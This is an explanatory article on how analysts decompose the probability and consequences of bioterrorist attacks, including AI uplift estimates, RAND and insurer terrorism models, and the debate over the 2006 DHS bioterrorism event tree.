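# Decomposition models of AI-enabled bioattack probability and consequence

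## How a bioattack estimate is broken into factors

In a decomposition model of bioattack risk, an analyst estimates several factors separately and multiplies them to get the expected harm from deliberate biological attacks. The usual factors are the number of people able to attack, the share who try, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the number of deaths if it does. Terrorism insurers and the US government were already using such models in the 2000s. Analysts use the newer models to estimate how the result changes when attackers have help from AI systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots.

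Analysts break a bioattack estimate into factors because there are too few past attacks to estimate the risk directly. There is no recorded mass-casualty biological attack in which the attackers used AI, and few attacks without AI are on record. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, cites three cases between 1984 and 2001, carried out by a religious commune, a cult and whoever posted a series of letters. Averaging these cases would not give a useful estimate.

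The evidence on AI concerns earlier steps in the chain. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it had blocked requests for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). One request was for help with a grant application for work with both medical and dangerous uses, so it is hard to say whether to count it as an attempt. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that the evidence on catastrophic AI risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI raises biological risk overall.

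As Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the number of bioattacks, their chance of success and the harm per attack are all unobserved, so the inputs are structured expert judgements with no outcomes to test them against. In cybercrime, by contrast, an analyst who misjudges how often hackers succeed can correct the figure using breach reports.

### The general formula

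Anterola and colleagues write the formula in a form that covers most of the models in this field:

**Expected deaths per year = sum over all pathways of (N × P × h)**

A pathway is one type of attacker following one type of plan. N is the number of attempts per year along that pathway, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average number of deaths when it does. Multiplying the three gives the pathway's expected deaths per year, and adding these up across pathways gives the total. In an invented example with two pathways, lone individuals make 0.1 attempts a year (one per decade), succeed 2% of the time and kill 10,000 people per success, which comes to 20 expected deaths a year. Organised groups make 0.01 attempts a year, succeed 20% of the time and kill 50,000 people per success, which comes to 100. The groups therefore account for 100 of the 120 total expected deaths a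 year, although they make a tenth as many attempts as lone individuals.

Analysts usually split N further. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) separates the number of actors from the number of attempts each makes in a year, because AI could draw in more people and let each of them work faster. Bioattack models more often multiply an actor pool (the people or groups able to carry out an attack if they chose to) by a radicalization rate (the share of them who try to make a weapon in a given year). *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this in its six-factor model.

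The product N × P is a yearly rate, not a probability, so it can exceed one. The lone individuals above have a rate of 0.002 successful attacks a year, or one in 500 years. If attacks arrive independently at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). Over a single year, this chance nearly equals the rate when the rate is small, so 0.002 attacks a year gives a chance of just under 0.2%. The difference grows at higher rates, and two attacks a year gives an 86% chance of at least one.

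This conversion also gives modellers one of their few ways to check an estimate against real events. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk. Suppose thirty years pass without a successful attack. If the true rate were 0.1 attacks a year, this would have only a 5% chance of happening, so a model with that baseline looks wrong. But the chance would be 74% at a rate of 0.01 and 97% at a rate of 0.001. The lack of attacks therefore counts against high estimates but barely helps modellers choose between lower ones. It is also evidence about the years before capable AI.

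Murray and colleagues favour small factors because experts find them easier to judge, analysts can match them to particular AI tests, and they show which step holds attackers back. But an explicit list of steps will miss some real paths to the same outcome, which an expert making a single overall estimate might have allowed for without naming them. And if five experts each picture a different attack when estimating their own step, the product of their estimates may not correspond to any attack that someone could carry out.

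### Stage probabilities

Analysts usually break the chance of success, P, into more parts than any other factor. They divide an attack into stages and give each a stage probability, the chance that an attacker completes it given that all the earlier stages succeeded. When every stage is necessary, P is the product of the stage probabilities. For example, four stages with chances of 50%, 40%, 20% and 50% give 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02, which is the 2% given above for lone individuals.

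Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the exact overall probability when each is estimated "given that all the earlier stages succeeded", by the chain rule of probability. If the estimates ignore that condition, the product can be far off. Suppose a hundred groups face two stages. Half are skilled and pass each stage 80% of the time; half are unskilled and pass each 20% of the time. Averaged over all hundred, each stage has a 50% pass rate, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true share that passes both is 34% (half of 64% plus half of 4%). The first stage eliminates most of the unskilled groups, so those that remain pass the second 68% of the time, and 0.5 × 0.68 gives the right answer. An expert estimating the probability of passing a late stage therefore has to consider the attackers who get that far, rather than the average attacker who sets out.

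Anterola and colleagues deal with this by estimating the stages separately for each level of attacker skill, though they concede that experts' figures may still miss some of the dependence. (Correlated stages, and what they do to the uncertainty of the result, come up again later.)

Another way to handle the problem is a Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables influencing it. The smallest useful network for the hundred groups has two nodes, with an arrow from "skill" to "first stage".

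| Skill of the group | Share of groups | Chance of passing the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 80% |
| Low | 50% | 20% |

The network gives a 50% pass rate for the first stage, and Bayes' theorem then shows that 80% of the groups that passed are skilled. Adding a third node for the second stage, which also depends on skill, gives the 68% directly, as 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2. This approach requires more numbers to be estimated, and there are few data on biological attacks to fill the tables.

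When an attack requires every stage to succeed, the product of the stages' probabilities can never exceed the smallest one. In the four-stage example, AI that made the first stage certain would only raise P from 2% to 4%, because the later stages would still stop nearly everyone. Anterola and colleagues make this argument about real attacks: AI may help a great deal with information but change little while physical work and hands-on skill remain hard. They consider this only temporarily reassuring, since laboratory automation and biological design software could lower those barriers too. The argument also applies more to the absolute level of risk than to its growth, because doubling the probability of any one stage doubles the product, however low the other probabilities are.

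Some stages can be passed by more than one route. An attacker fails such a stage only by failing on every route, so the chance of passing is one minus the product of the failure chances. If the 20% for the third stage in the example is the chance for only the best of three routes, and the other two have a 10% chance each, the chance of passing the stage is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 35%. P then rises from 2% to 3.5%, so an analyst who counted only the best route would understate the risk by more than two-fifths.

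Substitutable routes also weaken defences. Blocking the best of the three still leaves the attacker a 19% chance of getting through, whereas blocking a stage that has no alternative ends the attempt. But the formula assumes that the routes fail independently and that the attacker has the time and money to try them all. If the attacker can try only one, the chance falls back to 20%, and it is roughly the same if lacking one skill would spoil every route. Anterola and colleagues apply the any-route formula to two stages of their biological model and note that experts dispute whether it applies there.

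### What AI adds to the baseline

The baseline is the estimate without the AI assistance under study. To calculate AI's contribution, analysts subtract the baseline from the with-AI estimate for each pathway, then add the differences. Uplift is a narrower term for the change AI assistance causes in a person's or group's chance of success. Authors state it as a difference or a ratio, so a rise from 2% to 5% may appear as three percentage points or a factor of 2.5.

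AI can affect any factor in the estimate. The invented figures below start with the lone individuals and show the effect of changing one factor at a time, then all four together.

| Case | People able to attack | Share who try each year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100,000 | 1 in a million | 2% | 10,000 | 20 | – |
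| Larger pool | 300,000 | 1 in a million | 2% | 10,000 | 60 | 40 |
| Stronger motivation | 100,000 | 2 in a million | 2% | 10,000 | 40 | 20 |
| More success | 100,000 | 1 in a million | 5% | 10,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Greater severity | 100,000 | 1 in a million | 2% | 15,000 | 30 | 10 |
| All four | 300,000 | 2 in a million | 5% | 15,000 | 450 | 430 |

The four changes add a total of 100 deaths when each is made alone, but 430 when all are made together, because their effects multiply. The share of the increase that comes from, say, better technical help therefore depends on which other changes the analyst assumes are already in place.

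The table doesn't show that the same AI help can fit under more than one factor. If a chatbot teaches someone a skill they lacked, an analyst can treat this as an increase in the number of capable actors or in the chance of success, but doing both counts the same help twice. Planning advice is just as hard to assign to a single factor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper to the SaferAI methodology of Murray and colleagues, notes that such advice could change the number of capable actors or the number of attempts they complete in a year.

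The difference also depends on which baseline the analyst subtracts. Anterola and colleagues set their biological baseline before generative AI existed, while Murray and colleagues use attackers who use little or no AI. Neither baseline is obviously right for a company deciding whether to release another model when several similar ones are already available. If a kind of attack was impossible without AI, its baseline is zero, so the difference equals the entire estimate and the ratio to the baseline is undefined.

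The difference can also be negative, since better detection or faster vaccine development could reduce the probability or the consequence of an attack. Walsh counts AI as raising the risk of a scenario when it raises one of these and the other does not fall by more.

### From one number to a range

Very different dangers can have the same number of expected deaths. A one-in-ten yearly chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a million deaths both come to 10 expected deaths a year. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" and preferred "probability *and* consequence". Their paper, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, grew out of work on nuclear safety. It defined risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence.

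An analyst can sort the scenarios by severity and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to get a curve showing the probability of at least a given number of deaths. For Kaplan and Garrick, that curve is the risk, and expected deaths are only its mean. In response to critics who said that no list of scenarios is ever complete, they proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability the same way as the rest, using the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This puts a number on the gap, though for bioattacks very little evidence supports that number.

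Walsh applies the triplets to AI by pairing each scenario with a copy in which the attacker uses AI. Keeping probability and consequence inside one scenario matters because the two are not independent. A more harmful plan may be harder to carry out, and a more severe outbreak may bring a stronger public health response.

Experts might say that a stage probability probably lies between 5% and 50%, but few would say that it is exactly 20%. Monte Carlo simulation carries this uncertainty in the inputs through to the result. A computer draws a random value for each factor from that factor's distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats the process thousands of times. The products form a distribution of results, and the range from its 5th to its 95th percentile is the 90% interval.

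Walsh ran a small demonstration with 10,000 draws. The inputs were scores from an OpenAI trial in which 100 people wrote answers to five planning tasks, half using only the internet and half also using a chatbot. Walsh treated the accuracy scores as probabilities of success, multiplied the five, and assumed 100,000 deaths per success. This gave 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. Walsh calls these figures notional, and scoring seven out of ten on a written answer does not mean having a 70% chance of carrying out the task. The trial also found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The demonstration does show that raising each of five factors by about 28% more than triples their product.

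A 90% interval usually describes the analyst's uncertainty about the average number of deaths per year, not how much deaths vary from one year to the next. The baseline in the table above is 20 expected deaths a year, but there would be no deaths in about 998 of every 1,000 years and roughly 10,000 in each of the other two.

The middle of the range also needs careful reading, because the median and the mean can differ widely. The median is the value with half the simulated results below it and half above, and the mean is the average of all the results. Suppose the simulation produces five equally likely estimates of yearly deaths: 0.2, 2, 20, 200 and 2,000. The median is 20. The mean is 444, and nine-tenths of it comes from the highest value. The median shows what a typical run of the model gives, but weighing the cost of a safeguard against the lives it might save requires the mean, so it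 matters a good deal whether the estimate of 2,000 is credible.

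## Threat, vulnerability and consequence: how RAND and insurers modelled terrorism losses

Insurers had to estimate losses from rare, very large attacks long before anyone asked what AI might add. Terrorism cover almost disappeared from the US market after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A company that wanted to sell it again needed an average loss to set its price and an extreme loss to decide how much capital to hold. The US government also had to assess terrorism risk to allocate public money. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security divided $675 million in grants among the 50 urban areas it thought most at risk, although there was no agreed definition of terrorism risk. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005), a monograph from the US research organisation RAND, proposed defining it as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The Combating Terrorism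 Center at West Point later reviewed more than 60 works on the subject and found that the field still centres on these three terms.

### The three terms

**Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence**

Willis and colleagues define each term for one target, one type of attack and one kind of damage:

- Threat is the probability that someone attacks the target in that way during a stated period, such as a year.
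- Vulnerability is the probability that the attack causes damage, given that it occurs.
- Consequence is the average amount of damage, given that the attack occurs and causes some.

If a hypothetical railway station has a 2% chance of a bomb attack each year, an attack has a 30% chance of killing anyone, and the average toll when it does is 500, the risk is 0.02 × 0.3 × 500 = 3 expected deaths a year. Property loss requires a separate calculation because a bomb can wreck a building without killing anyone. If an attack has a 60% chance of damaging property (the vulnerability) and the average damage when it does is $200 million, the expected property loss is 0.02 × 0.6 × $200 million = $2.4 million a year.

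RAND's threat, vulnerability and consequence correspond to the number of attempts, the chance of success and the deaths per success in Anterola and colleagues' general formula, except that RAND's threat is a probability, not a yearly rate.

Each term also matches a way of reducing risk. Intelligence work lowers the threat, guards and detectors lower the vulnerability, and emergency preparation lowers the consequence. Willis and colleagues consider the threat the most uncertain term, since it depends on the goals and abilities of groups that analysts may not know about. Engineers, by contrast, can study how a building responds to a blast.

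An analyst gets the risk for a whole city by adding up the products for every target and attack type. This works if the risks are independent, but a nuclear explosion would change the risk at every other target within its reach.

### Cox's objections and the defenders' reply

With RAND's definitions, the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence is exactly the expected damage, but analysts often score each term separately and multiply the scores. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that this ignores correlations between the terms. An invented example with two stations shows how much these correlations can matter. Station A has busy and quiet years equally often, while station B is the same every year.

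| Station | Threat | Vulnerability | Deaths if the attack succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, busy year | 3% | 80% | 900 | 21.6 |
| A, quiet year | 1% | 20% | 100 | 0.2 |
| B, every year | 2% | 60% | 500 | 6 |

Station A's true average is 10.9 expected deaths a year, halfway between 21.6 and 0.2. Multiplying its average threat (2%), average vulnerability (50%) and average consequence (500 deaths) gives only 5, which ranks A below B. The product is too low because crowds attract attackers, make guarding harder and raise the toll, so all three terms are high at the same time. If the government can afford to halve the risk at only one station and follows this ranking, it will spend the money on B and save 3 lives a year, when it could have saved about 5.5 at A.

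As in the earlier example of skilled and unskilled groups, an analyst avoids the mistake by estimating each term given the ones before it, which RAND's definitions require.

Cox also objected that ranking targets by risk does not show how much risk a given sum of money would remove, a problem that better averages cannot fix. Suppose that, for the same price, new barriers would cut A's risk by a tenth or B's by half. They would save about 1.1 lives a year at A and 3 at B, so B is the better choice even though A is more dangerous. Willis and colleagues had already conceded that money might do more good in Des Moines even if New York faces a greater risk. They defended sharing out grants by risk only as the next best approach until someone measures what the grants achieve.

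Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended a more modest use of the formula, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether the subject is a terrorist or an earthquake. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can study the defences before they strike. Ezell answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that a toy example is enough to disprove a general claim, and that nobody had shown that the formula produced better results than random ones.

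The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a position between the two sides. The committee thought the three terms were a suitable way to break down risk, but found their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It accepted that analysts could in principle estimate conditional distributions and multiply them, but thought a simple product could not represent feedback, in which a choice that affects one term changes the others.

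That seems right, and it means more of the formula is usable than Cox would allow. Careful conditioning deals with the correlations. Feedback is a much bigger problem for someone deciding which building to guard than for someone estimating total yearly deaths, because an attacker who moves from one station to another changes the ranking more than the total. Most bioattack models estimate a total, but the objection applies again when analysts use them to choose between safeguards.

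### How a catastrophe model works

Risk Management Solutions (RMS) and AIR Worldwide already sold insurers models of natural catastrophes, and after 2001 both built versions for terrorism. These models calculate losses one event at a time. Willis and colleagues used the RMS model for their estimates and described its main steps.

The RMS model begins with an event set, a long list of possible attacks that each pair a target with one of 37 attack types. RMS wanted types that were distinct enough to model and varied enough to cover the range of possible losses. They range from bombs of several sizes to nuclear explosions, though Willis and colleagues point out that they don't include suicide bombers or tankers of liquefied gas.

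Modellers then estimate a yearly frequency for each event. For hurricanes, they can start from weather records. For terrorism, RMS asked experts how likely an attack was, which targets terrorists would choose, which weapons they could use and whether they would attack several places at once. AIR also relied on experts, using the Delphi method, in which panel members revise their estimates after seeing each other's anonymous answers.

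The RMS experts produced three outlooks for 2004. The table gives their main assumptions and what the model calculated for New York. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Outlook | Chance of an al Qaeda attack | Chance of an attack by other foreign groups | Chance of CBRN terrorism by al Qaeda | Expected deaths per year, New York | Expected property loss per year, New York |
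|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 33% | 0% | 0% | 221 | $265 million |
| Standard | 33% | 18% | 10% | 304 | $413 million |
| Enhanced | 40% | 18% | 20% | 401 | $550 million |

RMS calls these attacks macroterrorism, which it defines as causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or 500 injuries, or massive symbolic damage. If the two kinds of group act independently, the standard outlook implies a 45% chance of at least one such attack in the year. If that chance had stayed the same for ten years, the probability of no such attack would have been about one in 400. No foreign group carried out an attack with that many casualties in the United States in the following decade. This does not refute the outlook, which covered only one year, but it suggests that experts questioned soon after a catastrophe may overestimate the frequency of attacks.

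The experts had to judge what a group was willing to do as well as what it was capable of. In a paper for Congress, RMS gave the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could mount massive attacks on the British mainland but usually telephoned vague warnings because its supporters would not have accepted mass killing. A model based only on the group's capability would have overestimated the deaths.

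The companies used game theory to model how attacks would be spread across targets. A group that finds one building well guarded can pick another, so guards at the first building move some of the risk to its neighbours. The RMS model allows for this. It also lowers the chance of further attacks in a year once one has happened, on the assumption that security tightens.

For each event, the model then calculates a damage footprint, a map of how severe the effects are at each location. The footprint of an airborne release depends heavily on the weather, so RMS tries a range of conditions. The model combines the footprint with databases of buildings, their contents and the people likely to be in them to estimate deaths, injuries, property damage and lost business. An insurer can then apply its policy terms to work out its share of the losses.

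Willis and colleagues tested whether all this detail was worth having. They simulated worlds in which the true risk to each city differed from the RMS figures by up to a factor of ten, and measured how badly several indicators would underestimate it. An estimate combining the three RMS outlooks did best, population multiplied by population density came fairly close, and population alone did little better than guessing. The test favoured RMS because the simulated risks were always derived from RMS figures. But an event-based model can show what happens when terrorists gain a new capability, which a population count cannot, and analysts of AI need models that can do this.

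### From average loss to the exceedance curve

An insurer wants the average annual loss and the exceedance curve from the event set. The average annual loss is calculated like expected deaths per year, but in dollars. The exceedance curve is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, also with dollars in place of deaths.

Here is an invented event set with only four events.

| Event | Attacks per year | Loss per attack | Contribution to average annual loss | Chance of an attack at least this costly in a year |
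|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bomb | 0.1 | $100 million | $10 million | 10.5% |
| Destruction of a large building | 0.01 | $4 billion | $40 million | 1.1% |
| Large outdoor biological release | 0.001 | $50 billion | $50 million | 0.11% |
| Nuclear explosion | 0.0001 | $500 billion | $50 million | 0.01% |

The average annual loss is $150 million. The last column is the exceedance curve, calculated by adding the frequencies from the bottom of the table upwards and converting each total to a probability. Insurers often read the curve as return periods. The one-in-250-year loss, which has a 0.4% chance of being reached or exceeded in a year, is $4 billion here, and the one-in-1,000-year loss is $50 billion.

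The biological and nuclear events make up 1% of the attacks in this set, yet they contribute two-thirds of the average and all of the curve above $4 billion. Real models have the same feature because a bomb damages a building or a street, whereas an airborne release or a nuclear explosion can affect a whole district and thousands of policies at once. A contagious disease can also spread far beyond the attack site. Nine of the 37 RMS attack types are biological, which differ in release size or the number of people first infected.

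The RMS results give a rough idea of how much CBRN attacks contribute to expected deaths. Expected annual deaths in New York are 27% lower under the reduced outlook than under the standard one. They fall from 17 to 7 in Los Angeles and from 2 to almost none in Jersey City. Excluding CBRN weapons accounts for only part of these falls, because the reduced outlook also excludes every foreign group except al Qaeda. Willis and colleagues found that varying the CBRN threat had little effect on how the total risk was divided between cities. An official could therefore allocate grants between cities with a poor estimate of that threat, but an insurer would need a better one to decide how much capital to hold.

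Suppose the experts in the four-event example were wrong about the biological release, and its true frequency is once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000. The average annual loss then rises from $150 million to $600 million, and the one-in-250-year loss from $4 billion to $50 billion. The insurer could not tell from the record of past attacks which frequency is right.

### Why insurers leave out biological attacks

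Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to bring back private terrorism cover. The act requires insurers to offer it to business customers, and in return the federal government shares large losses without charging a premium. Under the terms in force since 2020, losses across the industry must pass $200 million before the government pays anything. Each insurer then pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million. The scheme does not cover losses above $100 billion a year.

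RAND studied who would pay after a large terrorist attack. PropertyCasualty360 (2005) reported on three of its scenarios: a hijacked airliner hitting an office tower, a biological release inside a building, and another outdoors in a city. Insured losses were not large enough to trigger federal payments in any of the three. This does not mean total losses would be small, because fewer than half of businesses had terrorism cover at the time and the federal scheme does not pay for uninsured losses. Carroll, LaTourrette and colleagues (2005), in *Distribution of Losses from Large Terrorist Attacks*, likewise expected taxpayers to pay little under the scheme except in very rare cases, such as a series of large attacks on major buildings, a highly effective outdoor biological release or a nuclear explosion. They found that a high fraction of the losses was uninsured in every scenario they examined.

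RAND's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Creates Effective Mechanism for Sharing Financial Risk* (2005) states that RMS was a partner in the RAND centre that produced these studies, so they are not an independent check on the insurers' models.

Low federal spending under the act may also mean higher spending on disaster aid, because businesses without insurance look to the government for help. Before the act was due to expire at the end of 2014, LaTourrette and Clancy estimated in *The Impact on Federal Spending* that the government would spend less with the act than without it for attacks costing less than about $50 billion.

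The act did much less for biological attacks. *Terrorism Insurance* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, found that insurers remained reluctant to cover nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological risks even with federal support. A year later, the RAND economist Lloyd Dixon said such cover was rarely available, according to Insurance Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007). The law permits this because it requires insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, so a policy that excludes contamination from any cause can exclude it after an attack too. Workers' compensation is the main exception, because state laws generally require it to pay whatever the cause of the injury.

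The invented event set shows why an insurer would want the exclusion. The biological release adds only $50 million to the average annual loss, but an insurer covering it in full would need $50 billion available. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost would be $2.5 billion a year, or fifty times the expected loss. Few customers would pay such a premium, and even the $50 million estimate could be off by more than a factor of ten.

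Dixon, Lempert and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* that requiring insurers to sell cover for CBRN attacks, without other changes to the programme, would do little good and could have significant unintended effects on insurance for conventional attacks.

The act was due to expire at the end of 2027. Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, reported that by September 2026 the House and Senate had each approved a seven-year extension, but with different thresholds. Hemenway (2026), in *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*, reported that on 8 December the House passed an extension to 2034 that the Senate had already approved, and the bill went to President Trump for signature. An insurers' association welcomed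 the vote. Its spokesman told Hemenway that terrorists keep changing their tactics and "no insurer can model that on its own", an argument the industry has used since 2001.

### What bioattack models took over

Later bioattack models still multiply frequency, probability of success and consequence, and rely on experts for numbers that historical records can't supply. Comparing estimates of the risk with and without AI is much like comparing RMS's enhanced and standard outlooks.

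RAND defined threat by target and type of attack, because grants go to places. Intelligence agencies more often count groups of attackers, and most bioattack models do something similar, since AI may change who is able to attack. Willis and colleagues counted only direct harm at the point of attack and accepted that the wider effects might be larger. In an epidemic, most deaths may occur far from that point, so mapping the attack's footprint on a city is of little use.

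Bioattack models lack claims data above all. After a hurricane, an insurer can compare the predicted damage with thousands of actual claims. The National Research Council judged the government's natural-hazard models to be near the state of the art, partly because analysts had tested them against real events. It still considered uncertainty by a factor of three to ten, or more, common in mature risk assessments. Terrorism modellers have the claims from 2001 and from a small number of bombings. In the first two decades of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the government certified no attacks for payment. Modellers of biological attacks have almost no claims data, and as long as most policies exclude such attacks, even a real one would produce few property claims.

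## The US government's 2006 bioterrorism event tree and the dispute over it

In April 2004 a presidential directive told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, so that officials could decide which research and defences to pay for. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, and completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths expected from terrorists using each one. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes them as 27 natural agents and one engineered agent.

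DHS also asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. The council's final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), described mathematical mistakes that had "corrupted results" and models far more detailed than the data could support. It advised officials not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS replied that nearly all the alleged mistakes were misunderstandings. Many of the arguments concern only this model, but the main dispute, over whether an analyst can assign a fixed probability to an attacker's choice, applies to most bioattack models.

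### How the event tree worked

The assessment is classified, so outsiders know its structure mainly from *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' review.

An event tree is a diagram that branches at each step of a possible attack. Each branch is one possible outcome of that step, with a probability that depends on the outcomes of earlier steps. A complete path through the tree is a scenario, and multiplying the probabilities along it gives the scenario's probability. DHS took the method from studies of nuclear reactor accidents.

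The 2006 tree had 17 stages, running from the decision to attack, through preparation, to the attack and the response. Twelve stages represented attackers' decisions, and the other five were chances for the authorities to detect or stop them. These stages allowed about a billion paths, so Battelle analysed each of the 28 agents in a separate tree. Many paths ended early because the attackers failed or the authorities caught them. The smallest tree had 1,184 scenarios and the largest had 192,928.

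If attackers used that agent, a typical scenario had a probability of about one in ten billion and killed tens of thousands of people or more. A scenario with that probability and 20,000 deaths adds only 0.000002 expected deaths, but 190,000 such scenarios together add about 0.4.

Dozens of experts supplied the branch probabilities, usually as a central estimate with a range. The committee reported that most of them worked for Battelle, while DHS said intelligence analysts had judged what terrorists would choose. Battelle then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 500 draws for each agent. Separate simulations estimated the deaths in each scenario from the number of people exposed, the spread of any contagious disease and the effect of medical care.

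Analysts then weighted each agent's results by the chance that terrorists would choose it. The experts had put about 80% of that chance on three of the 28 agents. The National Academies committee wanted DHS to show these figures beside the ranking, so that readers could see how much the ranking depended on judgements about terrorists' preferences. The final chart showed each agent's mean risk and its 5th and 95th percentiles. DHS had normalised these figures by dividing them by the total risk, so that the 28 means added up to one.

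### Complexity, precision and normalisation

The committee thought much of the model's detail gave a false impression of precision. One of its main examples was a model of contagious outbreaks that needed many inputs nobody had measured. DHS (2008) replied that the committee had reviewed a version planned for the next assessment, and the 2006 assessment had used this kind of model for only six of the 28 agents. If so, the committee's chapter on consequences did not cover most of what it was meant to review. Parnell and colleagues, who had all served on the committee, still maintained that the data could not support so much detail for any agent on the list.

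The committee also advised DHS to ask experts for single probabilities instead of ranges. Suppose an expert thinks a stage is equally likely to have a 10% or a 30% chance of success. The overall chance is 20%, so expected deaths are the same as if the expert had said 20%. *Review of BTRA Modeling* (Washburn 2008), an appendix to the committee's report, makes the same argument and advises DHS to "keep it simple". DHS answered that the ranges show officials how uncertain the ranking is, which is a good reason to keep them.

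The shortcut also fails when the same uncertainty affects several stages. Multiplying the averages then understates the chance of passing all of them, as it did for the skilled and unskilled groups earlier.

Washburn also thought the ranges on the chart were too narrow. They reflected the experts' uncertainty about the average number of deaths but not how much deaths would vary from one attack to another, which matters most for contagious diseases.

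Normalising the results hid the absolute level of risk. The National Academies committee pointed out that a cheap alarm system could cut expected deaths from every agent to a third of their previous level without changing any figure on the chart. The figures would also stay the same if AI tripled the risk from every agent. DHS said that its White House customers had wanted relative risk, and that it could easily undo the normalisation. Relative figures may be enough for comparing two vaccines, but they cannot show whether biodefence as a whole needs more money.

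Both sides agreed on one mathematical error, in the formula for repeated attacks. Suppose a first attack succeeds, each further attack succeeds with probability q, and the series ends at the first failure. The expected number of successful attacks is then 1/(1 − q), which is 10 for q = 0.9. The formula in the 2006 report gave 1.25, and DHS's first correction gave 91. DHS said the error did not affect the published results because it cancelled out in the normalisation, which is true only if it multiplied every agent's risk by the same factor.

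DHS had some reason to feel badly treated. The committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report, and it explained its harsher final verdict by saying that it had since received the full assessment. DHS replied that it had sent copies to the committee's chair months before the interim report came out. It also said that a simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking, though two methods can give similar rankings because they rely on the same mistaken judgements.

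### Attackers who switch routes

None of this affects the committee's main objection, that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as chance events. Experts estimated how likely terrorists were to choose each target or agent, and those probabilities stayed the same when anything else in the model changed. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more harmful than they had thought, the modelled chance of terrorists choosing it would not change.

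Suppose, for example, that attackers can take route A or route B, and a successful attack by either route kills 10,000 people. Experts expect 70% of attempts to use A, which works 20% of the time, and 30% to use B, which works 10% of the time. The expected toll per attempt is then 1,700 deaths, with 1,400 from A and 300 from B.

Suppose the government closes route A completely. If the analyst keeps the same probabilities, 70% of attackers still try A and fail, and the estimate drops by 1,400 deaths, to 300. But if those attackers all switch to B, the expected toll is 1,000, so closing A prevents only 700 deaths per attempt, half as many as the analyst calculated. If half switch and half give up, the expected toll is 650.

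DHS replied that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities, and that one committee member had agreed this was possible. This is a good defence of the original figure of 1,700 but not of the 300, because the analysts gave their probabilities for a world in which route A was open. They would have to give new ones for every defence the government was considering.

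Parnell and colleagues also argued that an event tree drawn up before 11 September 2001 would have multiplied several small probabilities and made the risk of that attack look insignificant. This argument is less convincing, because any one detailed scenario is improbable, which is why analysts add up thousands of them. An event with a low estimated probability can also still happen.

### Models in which the attacker chooses

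The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* sets out three alternatives. In each, the analyst works out the attackers' choices from their aims instead of asking experts how likely each choice is.

The simplest is a decision tree. It looks much like the event tree, but wherever the attackers have a choice, the analyst assumes they take the branch with the highest expected damage. Anything they do not control, such as whether the authorities detect them, remains a chance event.

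A defender-attacker-defender model adds the government's choices. The government buys a set of defences within its budget, the attackers see them and choose the most damaging attack still possible, and the government then limits the damage with what it bought. The analyst works backwards, finding the attackers' best response to each set of defences and then choosing the set that minimises expected damage.

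The committee's game-theory model repeats this kind of calculation with many random draws of the possible consequences and counts how often each choice is best. This keeps analysts from overlooking a threat that is almost as bad as the worst one.

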